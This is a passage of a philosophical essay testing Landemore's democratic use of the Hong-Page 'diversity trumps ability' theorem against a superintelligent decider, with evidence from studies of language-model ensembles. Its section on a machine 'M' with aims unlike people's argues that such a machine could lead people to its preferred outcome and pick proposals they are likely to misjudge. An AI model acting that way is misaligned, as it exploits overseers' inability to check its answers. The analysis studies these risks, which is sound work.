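Holman and colleagues' test is one way to find out whether a machine has such an advantage. The machine's operators could give it new problems and see whether its success on some predicted its success on the rest. They would not need to understand how it found the answers, but they would need a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

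Some landscapes may have no pattern to find. On those, better understanding would not help a superintelligence, which could outperform people only by checking more solutions.

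## Whether a superintelligent system is a bounded searcher

The usual definition of a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in *Superintelligence* (2014), compares the machine with people, while the difficulty condition compares its answers with the best possible ones. A machine could therefore be superintelligent and still meet the condition.

Chess programs have been far stronger than any human player for many years, but they still make mistakes. If one program beats another from the same opening position, once as White and once as Black, the loser must have made a mistake in at least one of the games, because no position is lost for both sides. Programs are certain to play perfectly only when few pieces remain and they can look up the answer in a table of every such position.

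The same program thus solves some positions perfectly but can make mistakes in others. A superintelligence would probably be like this too. The difficulty condition has to hold separately for each problem, so the theorem might apply to a superintelligence on one political question but not on another.

### What a finite machine cannot check

Suppose a government must accept or reject each of 300 proposals, and the effect of each depends on which others it accepts. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible packages, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A machine that had checked a billion billion packages a second since the Big Bang could have checked every package for at most 118 proposals, and one a billion times faster could have done so for at most 148.

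Cleverer methods can avoid checking every package, but they have limits too. Computer scientists have long expected that no method can find the shortest round trip on every map in a time that stays manageable as the map grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess on boards of any size, the time needed to work out who can win grows exponentially with the size of the board, a limit that also applies to a superintelligent system.

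A machine can also lack information. In Wooster Square, a technician knew about the high-voltage system under the bridge. A machine without that information might have recommended electric lights, however fast it could calculate.

However, a huge number of possible solutions does not by itself make a problem hard. If the 300 proposals did not affect one another, the government could judge each one separately and find the best package in 300 steps, although there would still be 2³⁰⁰ packages. Similarly, there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ round trips through 60 stops, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest one through 85,900 points, in a problem from chip-making, and proved that it was the shortest. They did so by ruling out vast numbers of routes at once. For example, if one known route is 100 kilometres long and every route that uses a certain road must be at least 110, all the routes that use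 that road can be ruled out.

The limits on machines also apply to people, who cannot check 2³⁰⁰ packages either. If a machine gets stuck on such a problem, the difficulty condition holds, but the theorem also requires that somebody can improve on the machine's answer.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem seems to set a stricter limit. David Wolpert and William Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered search methods that never check the same solution twice and learn a solution's value only by checking it. For any two such methods, A and B, and any number of checks m, they proved that

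Σ P(d | f, m, A) = Σ P(d | f, m, B).

Here d is any sequence of m values that a search might find, and both sums run over every function f that assigns values to the solutions. If all these functions are equally likely, no method does better than any other on average.

For example, suppose there are three solutions, each worth either 0 or 1. There are eight ways to assign the values. A search that checks two solutions will find a 1 in six of the eight cases, whichever solution it checks first and however it uses the result to choose the second.

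This result compares search methods that make the same number of checks, so it does not imply that people and machines search equally well. If we average over every way of assigning 2,000 different values to 2,000 solutions, a search that checks 20 of them finds the best one 1% of the time, and a search that checks 1,000 finds it half the time. But any search that leaves some solutions unchecked will miss the best one under some assignment of values, so a machine that searches this way cannot be perfect on every conceivable problem.

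The difficulty condition requires that the machine sometimes fail on the particular problem at hand. Its average performance over all conceivable problems is little evidence of that, because almost all the assignments in the average have no pattern, like Hong and Page's random ring, whereas real problems usually have one. For example, raising a tax from 20% to 20.1% has nearly the same effect as leaving it alone, but under a typical random assignment the two rates would differ as much as any other pair. A machine can exploit such patterns, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out one that does so perfectly on every problem a government will ever face.

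Such a machine still seems implausible, because some of those problems are very large and complex, with little data available. A superintelligence would probably meet the difficulty condition on many large political problems but violate it on many small ones.

### One machine that runs the whole relay

A machine, R, that could do everything the pool's members do could also violate the difficulty condition, without being cleverer than any of them. From any starting point, R works out where each member would stop, moves to the first new solution it finds, and repeats the process from there. It stops when no member would move. R therefore carries out the whole pool's relay by itself. When the diversity condition holds, that relay always ends at x*, as in the first step of the theorem's proof, so R is a perfect solver.

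In the four-solution example, R has no methods beyond those of φ1 and φ2, but it averages 1 because it can use both.

The theorem cannot apply to any pool that contains R along with the solvers it imitates. If such a pool meets the diversity condition, the other solvers meet it without R, because R moves only where one of them would. R is then perfect, by the argument above, so the pool fails the difficulty condition.

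If the others do not meet the diversity condition, R can get stuck, but only where all of them are stuck too, so none of them could improve its answer. And if R tried every possible order of turns and kept the best result, it would do at least as well as any group drawn from the pool. (On Hong and Page's ring, the agent with all twelve step lengths is a solver of this kind.)

The difficulty condition therefore excludes geniuses and, whenever the diversity condition holds, anyone who has learned everyone else's methods. This is reasonable for human beings, who do not live long enough to learn them all. Whether it is reasonable for machines is an open question, and a defender of Landemore would need a reason to think that no machine could learn them all.

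One reason is that rare ideas are the hardest to imitate. If 10,000 people can improve on a solution, R needs to imitate only one of them, but if only one person can, R has to imitate that person correctly. A machine that learns from examples of human thinking will have many examples of common approaches and very few of unusual ones. Imitation also takes time and computing power, which the model leaves out.

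Language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people, are the closest existing thing to R. The evidence in the rest of this section comes from present systems, which are strong but still fail in systematic ways. A superintelligence might not fail in those ways.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested whether a model can make a group diverse by playing different roles, such as a mathematician and a logician. They used three small models and had groups of 2 to 16 agents vote on answers to seven sets of questions.

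| Agents in the group | Highest average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 65.5% |
| One model, different roles | 66.0% |
| Different models, no roles | 71.5% |
| Different models, different roles | 76.9% |

Giving agents different roles alone added half a point, and using different models added six points. Two agents that differed in both ways did better than sixteen identical ones. But the single-model figures are averages over the three models, so they do not show that the mixture beat the best single model.

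Framing a question in different ways may work better than assigning a model different roles. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, Rosales and Miret (2025) put yes-or-no questions to one model in several framings and took a majority vote. On all three of their datasets, this was more accurate than a vote among different models. In Page's terms, each framing may have given the model a new perspective.

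### Copies that do not repeat each other

Under the no-second-wind assumption, a hundred copies of Terence Tao could do no more than one. Romaniega objects that real copies might get further with more time or by dividing up the work.

This objection has more force for machines than for people, because anyone with a model's files can run a hundred copies of it, but nobody can copy Tao. The copies can also give different answers to the same question, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random.

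Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave copies of one mid-sized model 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code or completing a formal proof. They compared 100 copies working alone with 100 copies working in ten teams of ten, where teammates shared notes on a forum. Each copy worked for 12 hours, and an automatic scorer picked the best result. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their average advantage was 27%. On the formal proof, the best lone copy scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best team scored 54.8.

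Their results also partly support the no-second-wind assumption. On one task, doubling a lone copy's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Having two copies work together for 6 hours each, the same total time, raised it by 5.4 points. A copy that has run out of ideas apparently gains little from more time, but it can gain from another copy that happened to try a different approach.

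Copies can also become too alike. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested a single team of 100 copies, it did worse than ten teams of ten. Teams did worse when one copy acted as manager and assigned work to the others, so dividing up the work did not help as much as Romaniega's suggestion might lead one to expect.

At equal cost, teams of this model beat a much stronger one, GPT-5.6-sol, on four of eight tasks. Working in teams therefore sometimes made up for lower ability, even though every member of a team was the same model.

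### Mixtures of models against the best one

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a contest close to the one in Hong and Page's proof. One group contained six different models, and the other consisted of six answers from the best of those models. Each group's answers were then combined into one. On a test of following instructions, the copies of the best model scored 65.7 and the mixture scored 59.1. The mixture contained the best model and five possible helpers, as the random group does in the proof. But the helpers' individual scores were as low as 25.4, against 53.1 for the best model, and Li and colleagues found that combined answers get much worse when the average quality of the contributions falls.

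Those models are now old, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found much the same with newer ones. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and had each trio vote. On average, the trios scored 10 percentage points below their best member on a hard set of questions and 2 points below on an easier set, because weak members outvoted strong ones. But when the models were of similar ability, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

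Voting can violate the never-worse condition, because a wrong majority can replace a right answer. An automatic scorer can enforce the condition by rejecting every change for the worse. In *Diversity over Scale*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used such a scorer to build something close to Hong and Page's group search. Five small models from five companies worked on 22 machine-learning competitions. In each of 200 rounds, all five rewrote the best program so far, and the scorer kept the best new version if it improved on the old one.

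The group removed 38.1% of the starting program's error on average, compared with 27.6% for its best member working alone. Individual scores were a poor guide to how useful a model would be to the group. Google's Gemma removed only 3.5% of the error on its own, but it wrote 26% of the group's record-setting programs, compared with 14% for the best individual model. Of the improvements, 59% built on a program by another member, which is the sort of teamwork Hong and Page had in mind.

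It gives weaker support to the claim that diversity trumps ability. Although the group wrote five times as many programs as each lone model, its lead over its best member was not statistically significant. A larger model beat the group in 16 of 21 competitions.

*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that design statistical models. A single strong model, GPT-6 Astra, did better overall than a mixture of models. It matched the best hand-tuned method after one run, while the mixture needed about eight. In one case, though, the mixture's error was less than half the single model's.

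Different models may be most useful when the aim is to cover many possibilities. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, had models write programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer, and sorted the programs by how they behaved. With the same number of attempts, four different models produced programs in 80.6% of the behaviour categories, compared with 59.0% for four copies of one model. But the strongest model's programs competed only slightly better when it worked with different models. Its best programs beat or tied with 85.0% of human-written opponents when it worked alongside different models and 82.5% when it worked alongside copies, a difference well within the variation between runs.

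### Questions that defeat every model

A question that no model can answer is like a point where every searcher in a pool gets stuck. Chen measured how common such questions are in three categories, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives comparable figures for a legal test.

| Questions | Models | Best single model | At least one model right | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
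| Competition mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Multiple-choice science | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 98.4% | 1.6% |

A system that could always tell which model was right would achieve the scores in the fourth column. Real systems score well below that. On the legal test, a vote among all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best model alone, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On a mixed set of questions, Chen tried several ways of predicting which model to trust, and none captured more than about a tenth of the possible gain.

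Multiple-choice tests also hide shared failures, because at least one of 52 models is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked for written answers, the number that every model got wrong rose from 0 to 10. The written-answer result is more relevant to political problems, which rarely come with a list of options.

A relay might fix some of these failures. Chen's limit applies to systems that choose among the models' own answers, but a relay can reach an answer that no member would have given alone, as φ1 and φ2 do when they start from a.

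Evidence from language models supports Hong and Page's claim that the best solvers resemble one another, which Romaniega thinks they assumed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. *When Agents Disagree* (2026), which applies Hong and Page's ideas to language models, adds that models from the same family share more errors than models from different families. A random group of models would therefore be more varied than a group of the best. Chen's trios suggest that the random group would often still do worse, because it would also contain weak models.

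### Right once and right every time

The strongest current models are close to perfect on many tests, so their remaining errors are some evidence of what a near-perfect solver might be like. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had got wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

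The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get every variant in a family right on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

That drop is smaller than it would be if errors struck at random. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time, but it did so 92.4% of the time. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

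Extra tries barely helped the best model, for the same reason. With four tries at a question instead of one, its chance of getting at least one right answer rose from 97.8% to 97.9%, while the weakest model's rose from 68.7% to 83.6%. So Hong and Page's assumption that copies add nothing is nearly true of the best model on this test, but false of weaker models and of copies that work on long tasks with many possible routes.

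More reasoning did not reliably help, either. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score for getting whole families right by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3.1 on visual ones.

Another model would often have been little help, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while hardly any failed on the other three.

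People failed on different questions from the models. They were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and among their easiest tasks were counting objects and reading text in pictures, where the models did badly. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64. Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose the models' weaknesses, so the test does not measure how common such weaknesses are. People averaged 90.8% on the questions they answered from the final test, less than the best models scored. Someone who is less accurate than the machine overall can therefore still correct it where it is stuck, as φ2 does for T, at least on tasks such as counting objects.

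## The assumption that everyone ranks solutions alike

The theorem gives all solvers the same value function, so it assumes they are always trying to answer the same question, as a person and a language model are when they disagree about how many mugs in a picture are steaming. Its never-worse condition also means that once somebody finds the best solution, x*, everyone else will accept it, since any move away from x* is a move to something worse. In a passage that Romaniega quotes, Landemore writes that the best solution "must be obvious to all of them" when they think of it.

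Wanting the same thing and recognizing a better solution are separate assumptions. People may want the same thing as a machine and still fail to see that its proposal is better than theirs, or they may understand the proposal perfectly and reject it because they want something else. Both are more likely with a solver that is very different from them and far more capable.

### A capable machine with other aims

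Suppose a machine, M, is as capable as the perfect solver S but assigns different values to the four solutions: 1 to b, 3/4 to a, 1/2 to c and 1/4 to d. M goes to b from every starting point, just as S goes to d.

| Solver or group | Average by people's values | Average by M's values |
|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 1/4 |
| M | 1/2 | 1 |
| φ1 | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| φ2 | 11/16 | 1/2 |
| φ1 and φ2 together | 1 | 1/4 |

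No solver could do worse than S by M's values. M does worse by people's values than any of the three original solvers, because it improves only a and makes c and d worse.

M therefore breaks the never-worse condition, as the faulty φ2 did when it moved from d to c. A more able φ2 would have avoided that mistake, but M makes no mistake, and greater ability only makes it worse for people. An early version of M that could get to b from a but stayed put at c and d would average 11/16 by people's values. If its builders then taught it to reach b from c as well, its average would fall to 5/8, and the finished M averages 1/2. By M's own values, the same improvements raise the average from 11/16 to 13/16 and then to 1.

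In general, a machine that is perfect by some other ranking always stops at that ranking's top solution, y, so its average by people's values is V(y), which may be good enough. A machine that ranked c above d but was otherwise like S would average 3/4, as much as φ1. If y were worth 0.99999, hardly anyone would notice the difference. But a machine that is perfect by one ranking can be useless by another, so "near-perfect" always means near-perfect by some ranking.

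Adding M to a group can prevent the group from ever finishing. Of the four solutions, φ1 is stuck at b and d, φ2 at a, c and d, and M only at b, so there is no solution where all three are stuck. From b, φ2 moves to c, φ1 moves to d, M moves back to b, and the cycle repeats. The same thing happens in any pool where people meet the diversity condition and M's favourite is not x*, because somebody can always improve on M's favourite and M will then go back to it.

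Without φ2, the relay does end, but always at b. If φ1 and M start from c, φ1 moves to d, M moves to b, and φ1 can't find anything better from there. Every other start also leads to b, so the pair averages 1/2, although φ1 averages 3/4 alone. Both members agree on b, even though φ1 values d twice as highly. People who cannot see how to improve on a machine's favourite solution may end up agreeing to it without sharing the machine's values.

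### Who has the last word

A real group has to stop at some point, so it needs a rule for settling disputes. The table compares four rules for φ1, φ2 and M.

| Rule | Average by people's values |
|---|---|
| M may make proposals, but people decide | 1 |
| Every change needs the consent of both M and the people | 11/16 |
| Anyone may change the solution, and a reversed change ends the discussion | 17/32 |
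| M decides | 1/2 |

The first rule makes M harmless. People accept its proposal to move from a to b and reject its proposals to leave c and d, so in practice M behaves exactly like φ3. Despite its extraordinary ability, M is then no more useful than φ3, the one solver that had nothing to add to φ1.

Under the second rule, the group can move from a to b but no further, because M objects to every later step. Crooked Timber's *Cognitive Democracy* (2012) points out that people may settle for a bad solution because they cannot see a better one or because powerful actors can veto the change. Here, φ1 knows how to get from c to d, and only M's veto prevents the move.

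The third rule is Romaniega's, and the figure assumes that each member who can move is equally likely to go next. The group never settles on d, even if it starts there. M moves the group from d to b. φ2 and φ1 can bring it back to d, but M keeps undoing their work until it happens to reverse one of φ2's moves directly, which ends the discussion at b.

Letting the near-perfect solver T decide was safest because it protected T's correct answers from people's mistakes. The better arrangement depends on whether people's own errors or the machine's aims pose the greater risk, and nobody can tell which from the machine's ability alone.

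### Whose ranking?

So far, V has stood for "people's values", which assumes that everyone has the same ones. In Landemore's example of the three French deputies, every city has a true value out of ten, so the deputies can only be right or wrong about it. But suppose one deputy wants the pilot programme to help the poorest residents, another wants it to produce the clearest evidence, and the third wants jobs for a declining region. They could agree on every fact about Grenoble and Caen and still disagree about which city to choose.

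Romaniega remarks that a shared value function seems to limit the theorem to technical problems, and he contrasts this assumption with two views in political philosophy. John Rawls held that free people will always have different but reasonable ideas of how to live, which he called reasonable pluralism. Gerald Gaus argued that they will also disagree about justice. As Romaniega reads them, Rawls allows people's value functions to differ but expects all reasonable people to agree on the best solution, while Gaus does not expect even that. Neither view satisfies the theorem's assumption. Romaniega sets the matter aside because his own criticism is mathematical, but the two views have quite different consequences for a very able solver.

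If people agree only on the best solution, they may still never reach it. Thompson's counterexample shows why if we read it slightly differently. If φ2 preferred c and φ3 preferred b, instead of both ranking them equally, the two would still cycle between b and c. All three solvers would agree that d is best, but a relay that started at b or c would never reach it. S would solve their problem at once by proposing d, which all of them would accept. On Rawls's view, as Romaniega describes it, a perfect solver would be especially useful because it could spare people an argument about second-best options.

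On Gaus's view, a perfect solver cannot exist, because if two citizens have different favourite solutions, any solver that stops at one citizen's favourite fails the other. No machine, however intelligent, could always find *the* best answer, and neither could any assembly. This doesn't help Landemore, because the theorem's proof needs an x* at which everyone is willing to stop. Deep disagreement about values therefore removes the argument for the many as well as the threat that a perfect solver poses to it.

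One could try to build a single ranking out of everybody's. Majority voting will not always produce one, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three deputies rank three cities like this:

- Grenoble, Paris, Marseille
- Paris, Marseille, Grenoble
- Marseille, Grenoble, Paris

Two of the three prefer Grenoble to Paris, two prefer Paris to Marseille, and two prefer Marseille to Grenoble. No value function can match these majority preferences, because they form a circle. Averaging the deputies' scores would avoid the circle, but somebody would have to decide whether one deputy's 7 means the same as another's. Romaniega argues that we might be able to observe what each person values, but not the "social" value function that the theorem needs. He asks what value a jury should assign to convicting an innocent person of one combination of crimes instead of another.

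The theorem could apply to ends as well as means if some aims really are better than others and people can be mistaken about which ones are. The set X would then include aims, and V would measure how good they really are. Landemore needs to assume something like this if she wants to say that a democracy chooses better goals as well as better ways of reaching the goals it has.

The theorem's conditions become very demanding on this reading. In the assembly of a slaveholding society, for example, the diversity condition requires somebody who can see that slavery is wrong. Including the enslaved would certainly meet that condition, which is a good argument for including them. But the theorem also requires the slaveholders never to vote for a worse aim over a better one. They had strong reasons not to be persuaded, and making the assembly more diverse cannot ensure that they meet this requirement.

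People sometimes learn what is worth wanting. *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, a 2023 chapter that the philosopher Jacob Barrett lists on PhilPeople, argues that social experiments can reduce uncertainty both about how to reach valuable goals and about which goals are worth pursuing. For example, a town might try a four-day week to see whether output falls, and find that its residents care most about having the same day off as their friends. The chapter also warns that an experiment may not yield the relevant information. But if people can discover their aims by living with the results, a machine that works from an exact copy of their current aims could be pursuing the wrong thing.

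### Passing the baton in a negotiation

People who think differently may be able to help each other even if they don't rank solutions the same way. In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), Barrett argues that the "baton-passing" in the theorem also works when people with different values bargain. He thinks the mechanism draws on more kinds of diversity than the theorem suggests, and that it can help explain how things improve step by step.

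For example, farmers and a nearby town might be in dispute over a river's water, with each side scoring the possible arrangements out of ten.

| Arrangement | Value to farmers | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed quotas | 4 | 3 |
| Quotas, with payments to farmers who save water | 6 | 7 |
| Quotas, with a new reservoir | 8 | 5 |
| Farmers take all they want | 10 | 0 |
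| Town takes all it wants | 0 | 10 |

Suppose neither side will accept a change that leaves it worse off. A farmer proposes quotas, which benefit both sides. The town's accountant would never have thought of quotas, but once the farmer proposes them, she sees that the town could pay farmers to use less than their share, which benefits both sides again. This relay has to end, because every step raises both scores and the number of arrangements is finite.

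The relay need not end in the same place every time. If an engineer had spoken before the accountant, the two sides might have agreed on the reservoir, and the farmers would then have refused to swap it for payments. Neither result is the single best one. The relay gets both sides away from the present rules, which is a large benefit, but whether they end up with payments or a reservoir depends on who speaks first or who bargains harder.

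A machine that knew both sides' values could lead them directly to either arrangement. It would be an excellent mediator, but no amount of ability would determine which of the two it should propose. It would need a rule for dividing the gains, and whoever chose that rule would be making a political decision.

Barrett's point gives Landemore's critics an answer to one serious problem. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of a book by the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, notes that people with different perspectives also tend to have very different preferences, and often different skills. If so, the theorem requires an unlikely group, whose members think differently but want the same things. Landemore expects people to think differently because they have led different lives, and different lives presumably give people different values too. The theorem has to exclude these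 differences in values, although bargaining can use them and Muldoon treats them as the key to a stable society.

However, bargaining works only if both sides need an agreement. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. In the river dispute, if each side had an even chance of winning such a fight, each could expect 5 from it, which is less than either would get with the payments. But if the farmers were 95% sure of winning, they could expect 9.5 and would turn down both the payments and the reservoir.

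A superintelligent machine with its own aims could be in the farmers' position. It might still accept people's help, since φ2 can be useful to a solver with any aims, but it would not need to offer them anything they wanted in return. Barrett's mechanism could therefore support bargaining among citizens, or between citizens and a machine they can refuse, but it offers little protection against a machine that does not need their consent.

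### Recognising a better answer

Even if everyone, including the machine, shares one ranking, the relay still depends on people being able to tell whether a proposal is an improvement. Benson's "oracle assumption" was roughly that they can, and how reasonable this is depends very much on the problem.

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said it took him "three years of Sundays". Anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found the factors. A factorisation from M would be as good as one from S, because M's aims don't affect whether the multiplication is correct.

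A relay helps little on a problem like this. No wrong pair of factors is better than another, so one person has no improvement to pass on to the next. These ties among wrong answers also violate the theorem's assumption that no two solutions tie. The problems on which people can most safely use a superior solver are often the ones where a crowd adds least.

Finding the shortest round trip is different. People can compare two routes by adding up the distances, so a relay can keep improving a route without anyone replacing it with a longer one by mistake. They usually can't tell whether a still shorter route exists, but they don't need to. The theorem requires only that they never leave the best solution, and comparing routes is enough for that.

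Long-term policies often fail even this weaker test.

| Problem | Can people tell which of two answers is better? | Can they tell that an answer is the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Factorising a number | Yes, by multiplying | Yes |
| Finding the shortest round trip | Yes, by adding up the distances | Usually not without a proof |
| Setting a pension policy for the next 50 years | Perhaps decades later, perhaps never | No |

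A country that raises its pension age can't observe what would have happened if it hadn't. Over 50 years, wars, new medicines and changes in the birth rate may matter more than the policy. So if voters turned down a pension reform that a machine recommended, an observer could not easily tell whether they had failed to see its advantages or had seen them and wanted something else. The machine's answer would be better by the voters' own standards only in the first case.

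A machine could sometimes help people recognise that its answer is better by breaking it into smaller steps. S jumps straight from a to d, but it could also lead people from a to b, b to c and c to d, and let them check that each step is an improvement. This fails when every path to the better solution passes through a worse one. Sweden could hardly have moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right gradually. It switched the whole country overnight in September 1967, 12 years after about 83% of voters had chosen to stay on the left.

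When people cannot judge a proposal at all, they have to decide whether to trust the solver that made it. Suppose they know that a machine is either S or M but not which. If they always accept its answer, they will average 1 with S and 1/2 with M. On their own, φ1 and φ3 average 3/4, so they should defer to the machine only if it is more likely to be S than M. More generally, if people average H without the machine and would get L from a machine with the wrong aims, deferring raises their expected score only when the probability that the machine shares their values is greater than

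(H − L)/(1 − L).

People who average 0.9 by themselves and would get 0 from the wrong machine should defer only if the probability that they have the right one is above 90%. If they average 0.3, the threshold falls to 30%. A society that handles its problems badly therefore has more to gain and less to lose by deferring to a machine it cannot check.

Partial judgement gives limited protection. If people wrongly accept a harmful proposal 1% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a machine that makes 100 such proposals has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A very able machine could also choose the proposals that people are most likely to misjudge.

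A long record of success would not settle the question either. M and S would find the same factors of every number and, if their makers scored them on distance, the same short routes. People could test both machines on thousands of problems with checkable answers, find them equally good, and still not know what either would do with a pension system.

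## What is left of the case for rule by the many

Landemore claimed that democracy is likely to decide better than any non-democratic procedure, including a benevolent dictator. A critic who imagines a superintelligent dictator with people's own aims could answer her like this:

1. Landemore's claim depends on the Diversity Trumps Ability theorem.
2. The theorem requires every solver to be fallible, and it requires people to be diverse enough that somebody can improve on any answer short of the best.
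3. A superintelligent decider breaks these conditions or makes them trivial.
4. So Landemore's argument gives no reason to prefer democracy to that decider.

The second premise is true of the theorem's proof. The third needs correcting, because only a perfect solver violates the difficulty condition, and a superintelligence would probably not solve large political problems perfectly.

This correction doesn't help Landemore. Even when the theorem applies to a pool that includes the machine, the winning random group almost certainly includes it as well, so the theorem doesn't compare the machine with the citizens alone. The critic's conclusion therefore follows even if the machine meets all the theorem's conditions.

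A defender of Landemore would do better to reject the first premise.

### A tendency instead of a theorem

Landemore could say that she has a case for democracy even if the theorem is trivial, as long as diverse groups usually do better than experts on hard political problems. Landemore and Sakai move toward this position, accepting that a single model cannot support the claim that many heads are better than a smart few. They also quote Page, who writes that nobody could prove that diverse groups always outperform groups of the best, and that he and Hong only identified conditions under which they do.

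This version survives Thompson's counterexample and most of Romaniega's criticisms, since they don't show that diverse groups usually do badly. But a tendency observed in some cases is a guide only to similar cases, and the experts in the simulations had three step lengths each, like everyone else. If ten chess players at a club usually beat their best member when they confer, it doesn't follow that they could beat a chess program.

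Without the theorem, Landemore's argument is therefore more believable when applied to human experts, but it barely applies to a superintelligence. Some critics doubt that the argument justifies democracy even among humans.

Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, argues in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?* that Landemore argues against too weak a version of it, because most epistocrats also want the many to rule. They might exclude only the least informed 5% of voters, and Landemore has to show that everybody would decide better than the remaining 95%. Brennan thinks an epistocrat should accept Hong and Page's result and conclude that the electorate should be large and diverse, though not universal. He adds that a class of economics doctoral students may together know more economics than one star professor, but the professor may know more than a whole high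 school.

Brennan is right that the theorem does not show that everybody beats nearly everybody. If its assumptions hold, the whole population always finds the best answer, so no smaller electorate can do better, but a smaller one can do equally well. His further claim that 200 million voters may do much worse than 5 million conflicts with the never-worse condition, under which extra people can do no such harm. So his real quarrel is with that condition. (He also describes the theorem as giving diversity and ability equal weight in predictions, which is Page's separate result about averaging.)

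Landemore's best answer to Brennan is that nobody knows which 5% of voters the country can spare. If only one voter had the crucial idea, excluding 5% at random would lose it 5% of the time. If two had it, the risk would fall to about 0.25%. But a political knowledge test does not exclude people at random. It might exclude most people who have depended on a benefits office, and so most of those who know how the office treats claimants.

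This is a good reason to hear from everyone, and some reason to oppose any test for voters. It is a much weaker argument against rule by a machine, because the machine could ask the claimants.

Ancell's *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* goes further than Brennan, arguing that Hong and Page's results suggest that at least some non-democratic alternatives would probably decide better than democracy. The later simulations make this plausible, because groups that mixed top agents with random ones often beat groups made up entirely of either. A government could appoint such a mixed council without an election.

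Romaniega also holds that the mathematics gives ability such importance that, properly applied, it would support a version of epistocracy. The theorem's assumptions partly support his view, because they require that nobody ever makes a solution worse and that somebody can always make it better. Anyone building such a group would exclude people who make solutions worse and look for people who can improve them when the others are stuck.

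It would be a strange epistocracy, though, because it would admit φ2 but not φ3 to work with φ1, and no test of individual ability could tell φ2 and φ3 apart. To choose between them, the organisers would need to know where φ1 gets stuck, and Landemore denies that a country has this sort of knowledge about its future problems. If the organisers did have this knowledge, and T were available, they would appoint T and the few people who can get it past b.

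### Nobody knows which problem comes next

Landemore replies to all such schemes that political problems are unpredictable, so nobody can pick the right experts beforehand. Suppose a country may face any of ten kinds of problem, all equally likely, and has one specialist in each. A specialist solves 95% of problems in their own field and 50% of the rest. The country has to choose its decision-maker before it knows which kind of problem it will face.

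| Decider | Chance of solving the next problem |
|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.5% |
| An assembly of all ten that always follows the right specialist | 95% |
| A machine that solves 90% of problems of every kind | 90% |
| A machine that solves 97% of problems of every kind | 97% |

The assembly's lead over the single specialist comes entirely from uncertainty about which problem will come next. If the country knew it would be an epidemic, it could appoint the epidemiologist and have the same 95% chance of solving it as the assembly. The uncertainty doesn't affect the machines, because they are equally good at everything. The assembly beats the first machine and loses to the second, and the result depends only on how able the machine is.

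The reply therefore does not apply to a solver that is best at every kind of problem. Landemore argued that no such solver exists among human beings, or at least that nobody could identify one. Landemore and Sakai explain this using Plato's cave, in which most people see only shadows and only philosophers climb out into the light. They write that when a problem is completely unpredictable, nobody can identify experts because there are none.

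A defender could ask how anyone would know that the machine is best across the board. If it had solved 300 new problems without a failure, a statistician could be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of problems like those. But those results would give no such assurance about a problem unlike any of the 300, as an epidemic of a new kind or the first war in space might be.

This is a serious doubt, but it applies equally to the assembly. A country that doesn't know what its next problem will be also doesn't know whether any of its citizens can solve it. Uncertainty is a reason to keep many sources of ideas, including people and more than one kind of machine. It isn't a reason to prefer the people to the machine unless people handle unfamiliar problems better, which Landemore would have to show separately.

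Landemore and Sakai also suggest a way to decide which problems citizens should handle. They use an index based on how often American newspapers mention uncertainty together with a given area of policy. Averaged over 462 months from 1985 to 2023, it gives these figures:

| Policy area | Average index | Suggested decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | 132 | Citizens |
| Entitlement programmes, such as food stamps | 126 | Citizens |
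| Taxes | 111 | Citizens and experts |
| Regulation | 110 | Citizens and experts |
| National security | 96 | Experts |
| Monetary policy | 96 | Experts |

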